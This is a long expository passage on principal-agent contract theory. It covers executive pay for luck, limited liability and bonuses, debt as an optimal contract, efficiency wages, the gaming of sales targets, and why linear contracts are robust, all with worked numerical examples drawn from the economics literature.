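Random checks can also save money, especially if each check is precise. If a check revealed effort perfectly and the owner could impose any penalty she liked, a tiny chance of a check would be enough to deter shirking.

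In most settings the owner doesn't know the probabilities well enough to do calculations like these. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb note in *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* (2014) that the informativeness principle shows more precise measures are beneficial, but that the benefit is hard to quantify and compare with the cost.

### Are executives paid for luck?

Simple versions of the theory predict that a chief executive's pay won't respond to changes in company value that the executive did nothing to cause, such as when a higher oil price lifts the value of an oil company. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001), in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, tested this with several measures of luck, which they defined as observable shocks to performance beyond the executive's control. In one test, they isolated the part of each oil company's change in value that came from movements in the crude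 price. They then compared how pay responded to that part with how it responded to changes in value generally.

Pay rose as much for a dollar the firm gained through luck as for any other dollar. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggested that some executives had gained control of the process that sets their pay and were skimming money from shareholders. The evidence on governance also fitted this explanation, since pay rewarded luck more at firms with weaker governance.

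The result for oil has held up. *As Luck Would Have It*, on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, re-examined the industry after it had changed a great deal and found that a 10% rise in oil prices raises executive pay by 2%. Pay was nearly as sensitive to oil prices as to other changes in company value.

Daniel, Li and Naveen (2020), in *Symmetry in Pay for Luck*, ran more than 200 versions of a test for whether executives gain more from good luck than they lose from bad luck, and found no such asymmetry. Many economists had come to believe in this asymmetry, which would be hard to explain except as skimming. According to Drexel LeBow, Daniel's business school, the earlier results could be replicated but did not hold over a longer period or outside the largest firms. This removes one argument that executives skim, though they may still be paid for luck in both directions.

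Paying for luck is less clearly a mistake. Holmström thinks removing the effect of oil prices entirely from oil executives' pay would generally be unwise, because executives decide how much to invest as prices change, and the adjustment would distort those decisions. Rival firms may also offer executives more when the whole industry is booming, so a company may have to raise pay to keep its own. *Should companies reward CEOs for being lucky?* argues that rewarding luck may also be worthwhile if it makes it easier for a firm to keep its promises about bonuses it can choose not to pay.

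Edmans and Gabaix (2015), in *Executive Compensation*, conclude that theory does not clearly require companies to remove industry shocks from pay. The governance evidence still counts in favour of the skimming explanation, but the fact that pay responds to luck does not by itself show that a contract is inefficient.

### When an informative measure is useless

Holmström's proof uses the first-order approach, which assumes that the owner only has to deter the agent from working slightly less. *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2019) considers agents with other temptations. In one example, a manager can pursue a sound project, shirk, or spend the firm's money on a far-fetched project that suits his own research interests. If he is tempted by the far-fetched project rather than by shirking, a record of his hours in the office has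 no value, because he would be at his desk either way. The owner needs an audit of which project he is working on.

Chaigneau and colleagues call a measure globally informative if it helps distinguish the intended action from every alternative. They had already shown in *The Generalized Informativeness Principle* (2014) that even such a measure can be useless. In their example, the agent can work hard or slack in one of two ways. Hard work succeeds half the time, and either kind of slacking succeeds three-eighths of the time. The measure is a report that is either red or blue. After a success, the two colors are equally likely if the agent worked hard. Red is twice as likely as blue under the first kind of slacking and half as likely under the second. Paying more for a blue report would deter the first kind but make the second more tempting by the same amount, so the best contract ignores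 the report.

The example depends on an exact coincidence, and a slight change in the probabilities or preferences would make the report valuable. Chaigneau and colleagues proved that globally informative measures are valuable except in a set of cases that has measure zero, as long as being unable to observe effort costs the principal something. For someone choosing measures, the more important lesson is to ask first what the agent is tempted to do.

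Limits on pay are a more serious exception. In *The Value of Performance Signals Under Contracting Constraints*, Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2017) studied a risk-neutral manager whose pay cannot fall below zero or rise above a cap. The best contract pays him nothing if output is below a threshold and the maximum if it is above. Another measure can affect his pay only by moving the threshold, so it is useful only if it provides information about effort when output is near the threshold.

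This may explain why executive contracts typically don't depend on how much creditors recover after a bankruptcy. The amount recovered could be good evidence of how well the executive ran the firm, but he will usually lose his job anyway, and the owners cannot punish him further. Chaigneau and colleagues apply the same reasoning to pay for luck, which may be efficient when output is very high or very low, but not in between.

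A measure can move the threshold in an unexpected direction. A low credit rating reflects badly on the manager, but it also limits the firm's access to finance, which makes high output harder to achieve and therefore stronger evidence of hard work. If this second effect is large enough, the manager should be paid more when the rating is low.

If the agent is risk-neutral and the principal can impose only limited penalties, much of the detail in a measure may also be redundant. *Mechanism Sufficient Statistic in the Risk-Neutral Agency Problem* (Demougin and Fluet, 1998) gives conditions under which the principal needs only a pass or a fail. In the paper's example, an inspector makes several independent checks, and the agent gets a bonus only if he passes all of them, so the number of checks he fails doesn't affect his pay. A risk-neutral agent doesn't demand the large premium that a risk-averse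 one would for such a gamble, so the principal can attach the whole bonus to the strongest evidence of effort.

### If the agent can shape every outcome

In the standard model, the agent chooses only how much effort to make, and this choice changes the probabilities of all output levels together. In *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems*, Georgiadis, Ravid and Szentes (2024) instead let him choose any probability distribution over output, though better distributions take more effort. He can then move a little probability from any one output level to any other.

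This leaves the principal with very little freedom. For every result x that the agent is supposed to produce with some probability, his pay must satisfy

u(s(x)) = k(x) + m,

where k(x) is his marginal cost of making x more likely and m is a constant. If one result paid more than this, he would shift probability towards it, and if it paid less, he would shift probability away. The principal can choose only the constant, and she sets it as low as the floor under pay allows. Likelihood ratios do not appear in the formula, so pay no longer depends on how informative a result is about effort.

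Among the outputs the agent is meant to produce, pay also never falls as output rises. Otherwise he would aim for a lower output, which would be easier and better paid. This rules out contracts like the one in Stole's example.

In *Contracting on Aggregated Accounting Estimates*, Bonham and Riggs-Cragun (2021) assume the agent can shape the joint distribution of all the measures, including those the contract cannot use. The best contract then pays the agent based on a weighted sum of estimates, one for each item the principal values, using the weights she herself gives those items. The weights do not depend on how precise each measure is or how strongly it responds to effort.

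This amounts to a rival informativeness principle, in which a measure is valuable for the information it provides about the outcome the principal cares about. If the contract can use that outcome directly, no other measure adds anything. For example, if everyone could see whether a project had succeeded, an inspector's report on it would be worthless, even if it contained a lot of information about effort.

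Measures still matter if the principal cannot see the outcome. *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* (2025) has the principal choose how much utility the agent can expect in each true state, then deliver it through pay that depends only on the signals she observes. Suppose the agent must expect 7 units of utility if the project succeeds and 2 if it fails, but the principal sees only a report that is right 90% of the time. To offset the errors, she has to pay him $58.14 after a good report and $1.89 after a bad one. If the project has an 80% chance of success, his average pay is about $43.52, compared with $40 if she could see the outcome. She would therefore pay for a more accurate report.

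The choice between the two principles depends on how much the agent can control. A repairman can take more or less care, but he can't arrange for a machine to last exactly 900 hours, so the standard model seems to describe his job better. An executive who chooses projects and strategy has far more influence over the whole range of outcomes. But no executive can shape the oil price, so we can't use a model in which the agent shapes every measure to decide whether pay should be adjusted for oil prices.

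## What changes when the agent cannot be fined for failure?

So far, hidden effort has been costly mainly because the agent dislikes risk. Selling the project to a risk-neutral agent avoids that cost, but only if he can pay the full price even when the project fails. Many agents can't, and employers usually can't fine a worker for a failed project. Economists call a minimum on the agent's pay "limited liability", and most models of contracts for AI services assume one.

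If the owner cannot use fines, she has to rely on bonuses. These can leave the agent with a rent, which is anything he earns above the least he would have accepted. *Moral Hazard* (Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo, 2016) treats the trade-off between incentives and rents as separate from the one between incentives and risk-sharing.

### A bonus without a fine

Suppose a project succeeds with probability 0.8 if the agent works hard and 0.4 if he slacks. Hard work costs him $10, he has no other offer, and neither side minds risk. Because hard work raises the chance of success by 0.4, he will work hard only if success pays him at least $25 more than failure.

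An owner who can impose fines pays the agent $15 after a success and takes $10 from him after a failure. His pay then averages $10, which just covers the cost of his effort. If his pay cannot fall below zero, she still needs a $25 gap between the two outcomes, so she pays him $25 after a success and nothing after a failure. His pay now averages $20, which gives him a rent of $10.

The rent is exactly what he could expect to collect by slacking, since a slacker still succeeds 40% of the time and 0.4 × $25 = $10. Working has to be at least as attractive as that. With pH and pL for the chances of success and c for the cost of effort, the rent is

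c × pL/(pH − pL).

The agent's rent depends heavily on how well the result distinguishes work from slacking. If a slacker succeeded half the time, the bonus would have to be $33.33 and the rent would be $16.67. If a slacker never succeeded, there would be no rent.

Hard work costs the owner $20 and raises the chance of success by 0.4, so she wants it only if a success is worth over $50 more to her than a failure. If she could see the agent's effort, she would pay $10 for it and the threshold would be $25. Suppose a success is worth $40 more than a failure. Hard work would then create $16 of value at a cost of $10, but the owner would have to pay $20 to get it, so she lets him slack. The rent only moves money from the owner to the agent, but her decision to avoid paying it loses the $6 of net value that hard work would have created.

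The problem shrinks if the agent has money he can forfeit. If he can put up $4, the owner takes it after a failure and pays him $21 after a success, which cuts the rent to $6 and the threshold to $40. If he can put up $10, the rent disappears. The rent also disappears if he can get $10 elsewhere, because the $25 bonus then leaves him no better off than his alternative. The floor therefore matters most for agents with little money and poor alternatives.

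### Why the best contract can be debt

When there are more than two possible results, the owner has to decide which ones to reward. If the agent is risk-neutral, the owner can again pay the whole bonus for the result that is the strongest evidence of hard work.

Suppose an investor finances a firm that will earn $100,000, $200,000 or $300,000. The probabilities are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 if the entrepreneur works hard, and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 if he slacks. Hard work costs him $36,000. Each contract in the table gives him just enough reason to work hard.

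| Contract | His pay at $100,000 | At $200,000 | At $300,000 | Average pay | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for the best result only | $0 | $0 | $120,000 | $48,000 | $12,000 |
| Debt of $180,000 | $0 | $20,000 | $120,000 | $56,000 | $20,000 |
| 60% of earnings | $60,000 | $120,000 | $180,000 | $132,000 | $96,000 |

The cheapest contract pays the agent a bonus only for the best result, because that result is four times as likely if he works. The middle result is equally likely either way, so paying for it doesn't motivate him, and paying for the worst result rewards slacking.

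*Limited liability and incentive contracting with ex-ante action choices* (Innes, 1990) studies this problem with effort that varies continuously. If neither side can lose more than the firm earns, the best contract gives the entrepreneur everything when earnings exceed some cutoff and nothing when they fall short.

Paying only for very good results invites cheating. Under the bonus contract, the investor keeps $200,000 if the firm earns $200,000 but only $180,000 if it earns $300,000, so she could gain $20,000 by sabotaging a very good year. After earning $200,000, the entrepreneur could secretly borrow another $100,000, report $300,000, collect his bonus, repay the loan and end up $20,000 better off. Dewatripont, Legros and Matthews (2003), in *Moral Hazard and Capital Structure Dynamics*, give sabotage and secret borrowing as reasons to require that the investor's return never fall as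 earnings rise.

Under this requirement, the entrepreneur's pay can rise by at most a dollar for each extra dollar the firm earns. If he gets $120,000 after the best result, he must get at least $20,000 after the middle one. The investor then receives $100,000 after the worst result and $180,000 after the other two, as a lender owed $180,000 would. In effect, the entrepreneur has bought the firm on credit for $180,000 and defaults if it earns less.

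Innes showed that debt is the best contract under these restrictions whenever higher earnings are stronger evidence of effort. For any other permitted contract, there is a debt contract that would give the investor the same average return at the same effort. A lender takes everything when earnings are low, so the other contract can't take more from the entrepreneur in those cases. For the averages to match, debt must take less when earnings are high. Switching to debt therefore moves his pay from poor results to good ones, so he works harder. The extra effort doesn't hurt the investor, because her return never falls as earnings rise.

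In the example, the investor keeps $164,000 on average with debt, compared with $160,000 if she paid the entrepreneur nothing and let him slack, and $88,000 if she gave him 60% of earnings. Debt still doesn't generally produce the first-best effort. When there is a risk of default, part of the benefit of avoiding a bad result goes to the lender, so the entrepreneur has too little reason to avoid it.

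The best contract also depends on which results effort makes more likely. In the example, an extra dollar of pay for both of the better results costs 80 cents on average, while an extra dollar for the best result alone costs 40 cents. Either change adds 30 cents to the entrepreneur's gain from working, so rewarding only the best result is cheaper. *The form of incentive contracts* (2012) characterizes the best contract using a similar ratio of incentive to cost. The best contract is debt if this ratio rises with the result, and a capped bonus if it falls. A cap might suit a salesman whose effort wins ordinary orders but who gets very large ones mostly by luck.

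Innes's model does not explain why firms also sell shares. *Capacity Constraints in Principal-Agent Problems* (2024) finds that if the agent's capacity for effort is limited, the firm should sell a mixture of debt and equity and leave the remaining equity with the people who run it, to motivate them.

Debt is also a poor way to share risk, because it leaves the entrepreneur with nothing after a bad result. If he is risk-averse, debt is no longer the best contract in Innes's model. Dewatripont and colleagues show that it can still be the best contract if the two sides renegotiate once the work is done. Stole warned that renegotiation can destroy incentives, but in their model the investor sees how hard the entrepreneur worked, even though she cannot prove it in court. If the entrepreneur has the bargaining power, he can replace the debt with a safer contract that is worth the same to her.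 He keeps the rest of the firm's value, which is larger if he has worked hard, so he still has a reason to work. Dewatripont and colleagues compare this with start-ups, which often borrow first and move to equity-like financing later.

### Paying enough to make dismissal a threat

A firm that cannot fine a worker for shirking can still dismiss him, but dismissal hurts him only if the job is better than his alternatives. The firm can make the job better by paying more than it would otherwise need to, which gives the worker a rent to lose. Economists call this higher wage an efficiency wage.

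Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, worked out what happens when every firm does this. In their model, effort costs a worker e per year. Firms catch shirkers at a rate of q per year and fire them. A worker therefore has a reason to work only if having the job is worth at least e/q more to him than being unemployed. The lowest wage that achieves this is

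benefit + e + (e/q)(b/u + r),

where the benefit is what he gets while unemployed, b is the rate at which workers leave their jobs for other reasons, u is the unemployment rate and r is the rate at which workers discount the future.

Suppose effort costs $10,000 a year, the firm takes a year on average to catch a shirker, b is 10%, r is 5% and there is no unemployment benefit. If unemployment is 10%, a dismissed worker waits about 13 months for a new job, and a wage of $20,500 is enough to deter shirking. If unemployment is 1%, he waits about five weeks, and the wage would have to be $110,500.

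At full employment, no wage would be high enough to deter shirking, because a dismissed worker would find another job at once. As firms raise wages, they hire fewer workers, and the resulting unemployment makes dismissal a threat. The unemployed would work for less, but firms turn them down because they would shirk at a lower wage. The model also predicts that firms will pay more where shirking is harder to detect or does more damage, even if their workers are no different from those at other firms.

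Each worker could instead post a bond, which he forfeits if the firm catches him shirking. *Do Deferred Wages Dominate Involuntary Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device?* describes this as the objection economists usually consider most important, but notes that explicit upfront bonds are rare.

Shapiro and Stiglitz argue that bonds may not work because workers may not have the money and because the firm could keep a bond by falsely claiming that the worker had shirked. Wages that start low and rise with seniority also let the firm cheat, because it can dismiss people just before the higher pay begins. Concern for its reputation may restrain the firm, but job applicants often cannot tell whether earlier dismissals were fair.

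The model leaves out workers' reputations. All workers are identical, so being fired carries no stigma. If it did, dismissal could deter shirking even at full employment. Shapiro and Stiglitz expected their mechanism to matter most in lower-paid, lower-skilled jobs, and did not claim it was the main cause of unemployment.

### When more noise means stronger incentives

The standard model predicts that a principal will tie pay less closely to a noisier measure of performance, because noise raises the risk premium. Field data do not consistently show this. Budde and Kräkel's *Limited Liability and the Risk-Incentive Relationship* shows that the prediction can reverse when the agent is both risk-averse and protected by limited liability, as many real agents probably are.

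In the simplest example, the chance of a good result is 75% with effort and 25% without. The agent's utility is the square root of his pay, minus 1 if he makes the effort. His effort is worth 4 to the principal. She pays him a bonus of 4 after a good result and nothing after a bad one, so his pay averages 3 and she keeps 1.

Now suppose the record of the result is wrong 5% of the time. Effort then raises the chance of a good record by only 45 percentage points, and the bonus has to rise to about 4.94. The principal still makes a profit of about 0.42, so she pays the larger bonus. If more than about 8% of records are wrong, effort costs her more than it is worth and she drops the bonus.

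The incentive in this example has to strengthen mainly because the principal can choose only between hard work and slacking, not because of the pay floor. In the earlier example without a floor, the gap between the agent's utility after success and after failure also had to widen when the result became less informative, as long as the principal still wanted hard work.

The usual prediction comes from models in which effort varies continuously, and there the floor matters more. Noise raises the bonus needed to get the same effort, but it also makes effort more expensive, so the principal settles for less of it, which lowers the bonus. Without a floor, she also has to compensate the agent for the burden of extra effort and risk. With a floor, he already earns a rent, and the rent covers any extra burden, so stronger incentives cost her only the additional money she expects to pay out.

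In Budde and Kräkel's example with continuous effort, a 5% error rate raises the best bonus by about 5%, even though the agent's effort falls by about 5%. Budde and Kräkel also prove that, for a risk-neutral agent with limited liability, a little noise strengthens incentives whenever he has a better than even chance of earning the bonus. If the agent is risk-averse instead, the effect depends on how quickly the returns to effort diminish and how strongly he responds to a larger bonus, so noise may still weaken incentives.

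## Why are real contracts so much simpler than the theoretical optimum?

The payment rule depends on each result's likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of that result with and without effort, so it should produce a different pay schedule for almost every job. Real pay schedules are much more alike. Salespeople and real estate agents earn commissions, and sharecroppers often split the harvest equally with the landowner. Holmström concedes that the basic model can't explain this similarity, because piece rates are too common for all the jobs that use them to have similar likelihood ratios.

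*Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) gives an example of an odd-looking optimal contract. A project can earn 1, 1.1, 4.9, 5, 5.1 or 5.2, and a risk-neutral agent can choose among four ways of working. The best contract pays him about 0.15 if the project earns 4.9, 3.93 if it earns 5, and 2.04 if it earns 5.1. It pays nothing for the other three results, including the highest, 5.2.

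The principal keeps about 2.95 on average under this contract. If she can only offer a fixed share of the result, her best choice is to offer nothing and keep the 2.01 that the agent produces without effort. Using a simple contract lowers her profit by nearly a third in this example, so the popularity of simple contracts needs explaining.

### A penalty that almost never happens

Mirrlees produced the example that troubled economists most. Output is effort plus noise that follows a bell curve. Suppose hard work raises average output by one standard deviation (a measure of the curve's width). The owner pays a flat wage, minus a fixed penalty if output falls below a cutoff.

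In the table, the cutoff is the number of standard deviations below a hard worker's average. The last two columns are multiples of the utility cost of hard work.

| Cutoff | Chance that a hard worker falls below it | Chance that a slacker does | Penalty that deters slacking | Average burden on a hard worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 50% | 2.9 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 16% | 7.4 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 47 | 0.06 |
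| 4 | 0.003% | 0.13% | 759 | 0.02 |

The owner has to raise the flat wage to compensate a hard worker for the average burden in the last column. As she lowers the cutoff, she needs a much harsher penalty, but the burden shrinks because the penalty falls more disproportionately on slackers. A slacker is about three times as likely as a hard worker to fall below the first cutoff, and 43 times as likely to fall below the fourth. This ratio grows without limit as the cutoff falls, so she can get as close as she likes to the first-best. She never reaches it, because without a penalty the agent would slack.

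For the same reason, no contract can satisfy the payment rule at every output here. At very low outputs, fL/fH becomes so large that the right-hand side of the rule is negative, while the left-hand side, 1/u′, is always positive.

Stole sketches a proof for continuous effort e. The score is then (x − e)/σ², where x is output and σ² is the variance of the noise. It falls without limit as output falls. The agent's average loss from the penalty is at most a constant divided by the size of the score at the cutoff, so the loss shrinks towards zero as the cutoff falls.

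Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic. For one thing, it requires an agent whose utility has no lower limit, such as logarithmic utility, which falls without limit as pay approaches zero. Suppose hard work lowers the agent's utility by 0.2 units and his flat wage is $50,000. With the third cutoff, the owner would have to cut the agent's pay to about $4, and with the fourth, to a sum far too small to pay in any currency.

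The owner would also have to know the odds of events she will almost never see. Suppose a flood ruins the output one time in a thousand, however hard the agent works. At the fourth cutoff, the average burden on a hard-working agent then rises from 0.02 to 0.78 times the cost of his effort, because floods now cause most of the penalties.

### How agents game targets

The penalty scheme also relies on the agent choosing his effort once, before he learns anything about his luck. In most jobs he can see how he is doing and adjust his effort.

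Suppose a salesman earns a $2,000 bonus if he makes 20 sales in a month. If he has only 12 with a day left, another sale would earn him nothing, so he saves it for next month. If he has 19, the next sale is worth $2,000. Once he reaches 20, he again has a reason to delay orders. If 15 customers are ready to buy each month, he can delay five of January's orders until February and collect a bonus without selling anything extra. A commission of $100 per sale would pay him the same for every sale, whenever he made it.

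Holmström says this kind of gaming is common and cites two studies. Healy (1985), in *The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions*, found that managers made accounting choices that fitted the incentives in their bonus plans. Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, found that manufacturers sold more at the end of their fiscal years and less at the beginning, as one would expect if their staff were working towards annual targets.

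Agents can also game a threshold by trading with each other. A sharecropper who is just short of a target can buy grain from a neighbor who is far from reaching one. Stole notes that when many agents can trade output, only a linear contract is feasible, because they will arbitrage away any other kind.

### Holmström and Milgrom's answer

Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Incentives* (1987) models an agent who can keep adjusting his effort. In each period, he chooses his effort knowing everything that has happened so far, then sells either one unit or nothing. The principal pays him at the end, and his pay can depend on the whole sequence of sales.

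The agent's utility is exponential,

u = 1 − exp[−r(m − c(e))],

where m is money, c(e) is the cost of effort in money, and r measures his aversion to risk. With this utility, the agent's dislike of a given gamble doesn't depend on how rich he is. Bonuses from earlier sales therefore don't affect how he responds to the next one, and each period presents the principal with the same problem. The best solution is a base payment for each period and the same bonus for every sale, which makes total pay linear in total sales.

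The principal ignores when the sales happened, which seems to violate the informativeness principle. According to Holmström, the principal wants the same effort in every period, and the timing of sales doesn't help her get it.

The model also has a continuous version, in which total output follows a Brownian motion, a path that wanders at random around a trend. The agent's effort at each moment sets the trend but not how much output wanders around it. Under the best contract he always works equally hard, so final output is effort plus bell-curve noise, as in Mirrlees's example. But the rare penalty no longer works well, because the agent can watch output and work hard only when it nears the cutoff.

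Holmström argues that the usual optimal contract is complex because the agent chooses only his level of effort, while the principal chooses a payment for every possible result. She can therefore exploit every irregularity in the probabilities of those results. If the agent can adjust his effort in response to his own progress, he can produce almost any distribution of final output, which leaves her much less to exploit.

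### The best share

A linear contract pays s(x) = αx + β, where α is the agent's share and β is a fixed payment. Output is x = e + noise, and the noise has variance σ². The variance of the agent's pay is therefore α²σ². With exponential utility and bell-curve noise, the risk premium is exactly ½r times that variance, so his certainty equivalent is

αe + β − c(e) − ½rα²σ².

He chooses the effort at which one more unit costs him as much as it earns him, c′(e) = α. The principal's average profit is (1 − α)e − β. Adding the two gives the total surplus,

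e − c(e) − ½rα²σ².

The fixed payment cancels out of the surplus because the payment only divides it between the principal and the agent. The best contract therefore uses the share that maximizes the surplus.

Raising the share by a small amount raises effort by 1/c″ times that amount, where c″ is the rate at which the marginal cost of effort rises. Each extra unit of effort adds 1 − c′(e) = 1 − α to the surplus. The larger share also raises the risk premium at a rate of rασ². At the best share, the gain equals the cost:

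(1 − α)/c″ = rασ², which gives α = 1/(1 + rσ²c″).

The agent's share is lower if he dislikes risk more (a larger r) or the measure is noisier (a larger σ²). It is also lower if c″ is larger, because he then responds less to a stronger incentive, so the principal gets less effort for the same risk premium. If r or σ² is zero, he gets all of each extra dollar.

Suppose c(e) = e²/2 and r = 1, so that c″ is also 1.

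| Variance of the noise | Agent's share | Effort | Output minus effort cost | Risk premium | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.1 |

The first row shows the first-best outcome. With a variance of 1, half the surplus is lost, equally from the agent's lower effort and his risk premium. With a variance of 4, the risk premium is smaller because the principal ties so little pay to output. Most of the loss comes from the effort she no longer tries to induce. Keeping the share at 0.5 would have lowered the surplus further, to −0.125.

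Holmström regards the formula as more tractable than later alternatives, but it relies on the agent adjusting his effort as he goes. If he chose his effort once and for all, Mirrlees's penalty would beat any linear contract. The formula also assumes exponential utility, which means that the agent's wealth doesn't affect his attitude to risk. That is a strong assumption, because most people would presumably worry less about a $1,000 gamble if they had a million dollars.

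### When the principal doesn't know what the agent can do

Holmström and Milgrom suspected that linear contracts are popular mainly because they are robust, and that no traditional model, in which the principal assigns probabilities to everything, could show this well. In Carroll's (2015) *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, the principal knows only some of the agent's possible actions and assigns no probabilities to the others. She judges a contract by its guarantee, the lowest average profit it could leave her with, whatever else the agent can do. Both sides are risk-neutral, and pay can't be negative.

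Suppose she knows of one action, which yields $100 on average and costs the agent $25. If she offers him a share α, he can count on 100α − 25. He will choose something else only if it leaves him at least as well off. No action has a negative cost, so his average pay must be at least 100α − 25 too. For each dollar he receives, she keeps (1 − α)/α dollars, which guarantees her at least

(1 − α)/α × (100α − 25).

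A share of 40% guarantees her $22.50, a share of 50% guarantees $25, and a share of 60% about $23.30. In general, if the known action yields Y on average and costs c, the guarantee is

Y + c − αY − c/α.

The guarantee is largest when α = √(c/Y), where it equals (√Y − √c)². In this example, the best share is √(25/100) = 0.5 and the guarantee is (10 − 5)² = $25. If the principal knows of several actions, she bases the share on the one with the largest √Y − √c.

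In the worst case, the agent has another action available that takes no effort and yields $50 on average. He gets $25 of that, the same as he would get from the known action after his costs, and the principal gets the other $25. If he takes the known action instead, she keeps $50.

A principal who was certain that the agent's only alternative was to produce nothing would offer him 25% and keep $75. But that share only just covers his costs, so he would switch to any effortless alternative that yielded more than nothing, and her guaranteed profit would be zero. By offering a larger share, she gives up $25 of profit if he has no such alternative, but protects herself if he does.

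Nonlinear contracts do worse. Debt, for example, is often the best contract when the principal knows the odds. Suppose output can be as high as $200, the known action yields exactly $100, and the agent owes the principal the first $50. The agent keeps $50, or $25 after the $25 cost of his effort. An effortless gamble that yields $200 one time in six and otherwise nothing also gives him $25 on average, but if he takes it, the principal gets only $8.33 on average. No level of debt guarantees her more than about $8.80.

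Carroll proved that no contract of any shape has a better guarantee than the best linear one. All the principal knows is that the agent will earn at least what the known action offers him. To turn this into a guarantee for herself, she needs a rule of the form

her profit ≥ k + λ × his pay

that holds at every output. For any contract with a worthwhile guarantee, Carroll finds such a rule by drawing a straight line that touches the pay schedule from above. He then makes that line the new contract. The agent earns at least as much as before at every output, so the known action offers him at least as much, and the principal's guarantee is no lower. If the line includes a fixed payment, she can drop it without affecting his choice.

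The result still holds if the agent has only one action that the principal doesn't know about, or if the agent must expect some minimum payoff before accepting the contract. Carroll shows that linear contracts also remain best if the principal knows a lower limit on the cost of producing any given average output. This answers the objection that the worst case lets the agent produce a lot of output for free.

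The result requires a floor on pay, because without one the principal could sell the project to the agent for $75 and guarantee herself the full surplus. The result also fails if an undesirable action might benefit the agent greatly, for example if he could steal the output, because no contract then guarantees the principal anything.

Carroll and Meng (2016), in *Robust contracting with additive noise*, start from the idea that linear contracts are reliable because they give the same incentive at every level of output. In their model, the agent sees the shock to output before choosing his effort, much like the salesman near the end of the month. They show that such a model can also justify linear contracts.

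### Choosing the share at random

Carroll suggested that the principal could improve her guarantee by drawing a contract at random, but left open which draw would be best. Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, find the best draw and show that every contract in it can be linear. In the example with a $100 output and a $25 cost, she draws the agent's share from between zero and about 62%, with higher shares more likely. Her guarantee rises from $25 to about $38. In other cases the gain can be arbitrarily large.

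Randomizing the share helps the principal because the worst alternative for her depends on the share she offers. An effortless action that yields $50 does the most damage at a 50% share. At 30%, the agent would still choose it over the known action, but she would keep $35. The agent sees the share before he acts, so he bears no extra uncertainty. But randomizing helps only if the agent's options don't depend on which share is drawn. If the worst case could differ for each share, she could guarantee herself no more than Carroll's $25.

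Employers rarely seem to choose commission rates by lottery, which counts against the idea that they literally maximize a guarantee. Carroll offers a looser interpretation, in which people who can't fully describe or solve their problem settle for a contract that does reasonably well across many rough versions of it. Kambhampati and colleagues list several related models in which the contract with the best guarantee is not linear, so whether a linear contract is best depends on what the principal is unsure about.

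### How much a linear contract can lose

A principal who knows all the probabilities can calculate the best contract, but she may still prefer a linear one if it costs her little. Dütting and colleagues worked out how much she could lose by using a linear contract, again assuming that both parties are risk-neutral and that pay can't be negative.

In one example, the agent produces output worth 1 without effort, or 3 with effort that costs him 4/3. The best contract pays him 4/3 if he produces 3 and nothing if he produces 1, so the principal keeps 5/3. A linear contract pays him a fixed share of whatever he produces, including the 1 he would have produced without effort. That share must be at least two-thirds to make effort worthwhile, which leaves the principal with at most 1.

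With n possible actions, the best linear contract earns the principal at least 1/n of what the best contract would. The loss also grows no faster than the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest average results, or between the highest and lowest costs. These bounds hold even if she compares her profit with the entire first-best surplus.

The cases that reach the bound look extreme. In one example with four actions, the average results are 1, 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000, but the costs rise almost as fast, so the surpluses are only 1, 1.99, 2.98 and 3.97. To get the agent to take the second action, the principal has to offer 99% of the result, and for the third, 99.99%. Whatever share she offers, she keeps no more than 1, while a more complex contract could earn her nearly 4. Dütting and colleagues conclude that a linear contract is far from optimal only if the agent has many actions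 and both their results and their costs vary enormously.

This bound is reassuring about extreme losses, but it's a weak argument for linear contracts. With ten possible actions, it guarantees only a tenth of the best profit. If the number of actions is unlimited and there are three or more possible results, it guarantees nothing.

*The Complexity of Contracts* (2020) considers an agent who will take the recommended action even if another would be slightly better for him. For any given limit on how much better the other action can be, a linear contract earns the principal a fixed fraction of the first-best surplus, regardless of the number of actions.

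The principal may also be unsure what type of agent she faces. *Bayesian Agency* (2021) constructs cases in which the loss from using a linear contract grows in proportion to the number of possible types, even if each type has only two actions. But *Approximate Optimality of Linear Contracts Under Uncertainty* (2022) shows that with enough uncertainty about the agent, a linear contract comes close to the optimal contract, and even to the first-best surplus. The bad cases therefore seem to require uncertainty narrow enough for a complex contract to exploit.

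A linear contract is also easier to find by trial and error. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, describe a principal who offers a contract in each of S rounds and sees only the results. Her regret is the total profit she loses by not using the best contract of the same kind from the start. For linear contracts, Zhu and colleagues (2023) showed that she can keep regret from growing faster than about S^(2/3). For contracts with a separate payment for each of m results, regret must grow at least as fast as S^(1 − 1/(m + 2)) in the worst case.

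Over a million rounds with ten possible results, a principal learning the best share loses about 1% of the largest possible profit per round, while one learning ten separate payments loses about 30%, ignoring constant factors. If she sets the share slightly too high, she loses only the small overpayment, so she can err in that direction. With ten separate payments, a small error can more easily lead the agent to switch to a much worse action. The hardest cases involve a huge number of actions, and Dütting and colleagues note that learning is easier if the agent has only a few.

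### What each explanation requires

| Explanation | What the principal knows | Agent's attitude to risk | Limit on pay | What a linear contract achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holmström and Milgrom, 1987 | everything except effort | averse, regardless of wealth | none | the highest average profit |
| Carroll | some of the agent's actions | neutral | never negative | the best guarantee from a single contract |
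| Dütting and colleagues, averages | the cost and average result of every action | neutral | never negative | the best guarantee |
| Dütting and colleagues, bounds | everything except the action | neutral | never negative | at least 1/n of the best profit |

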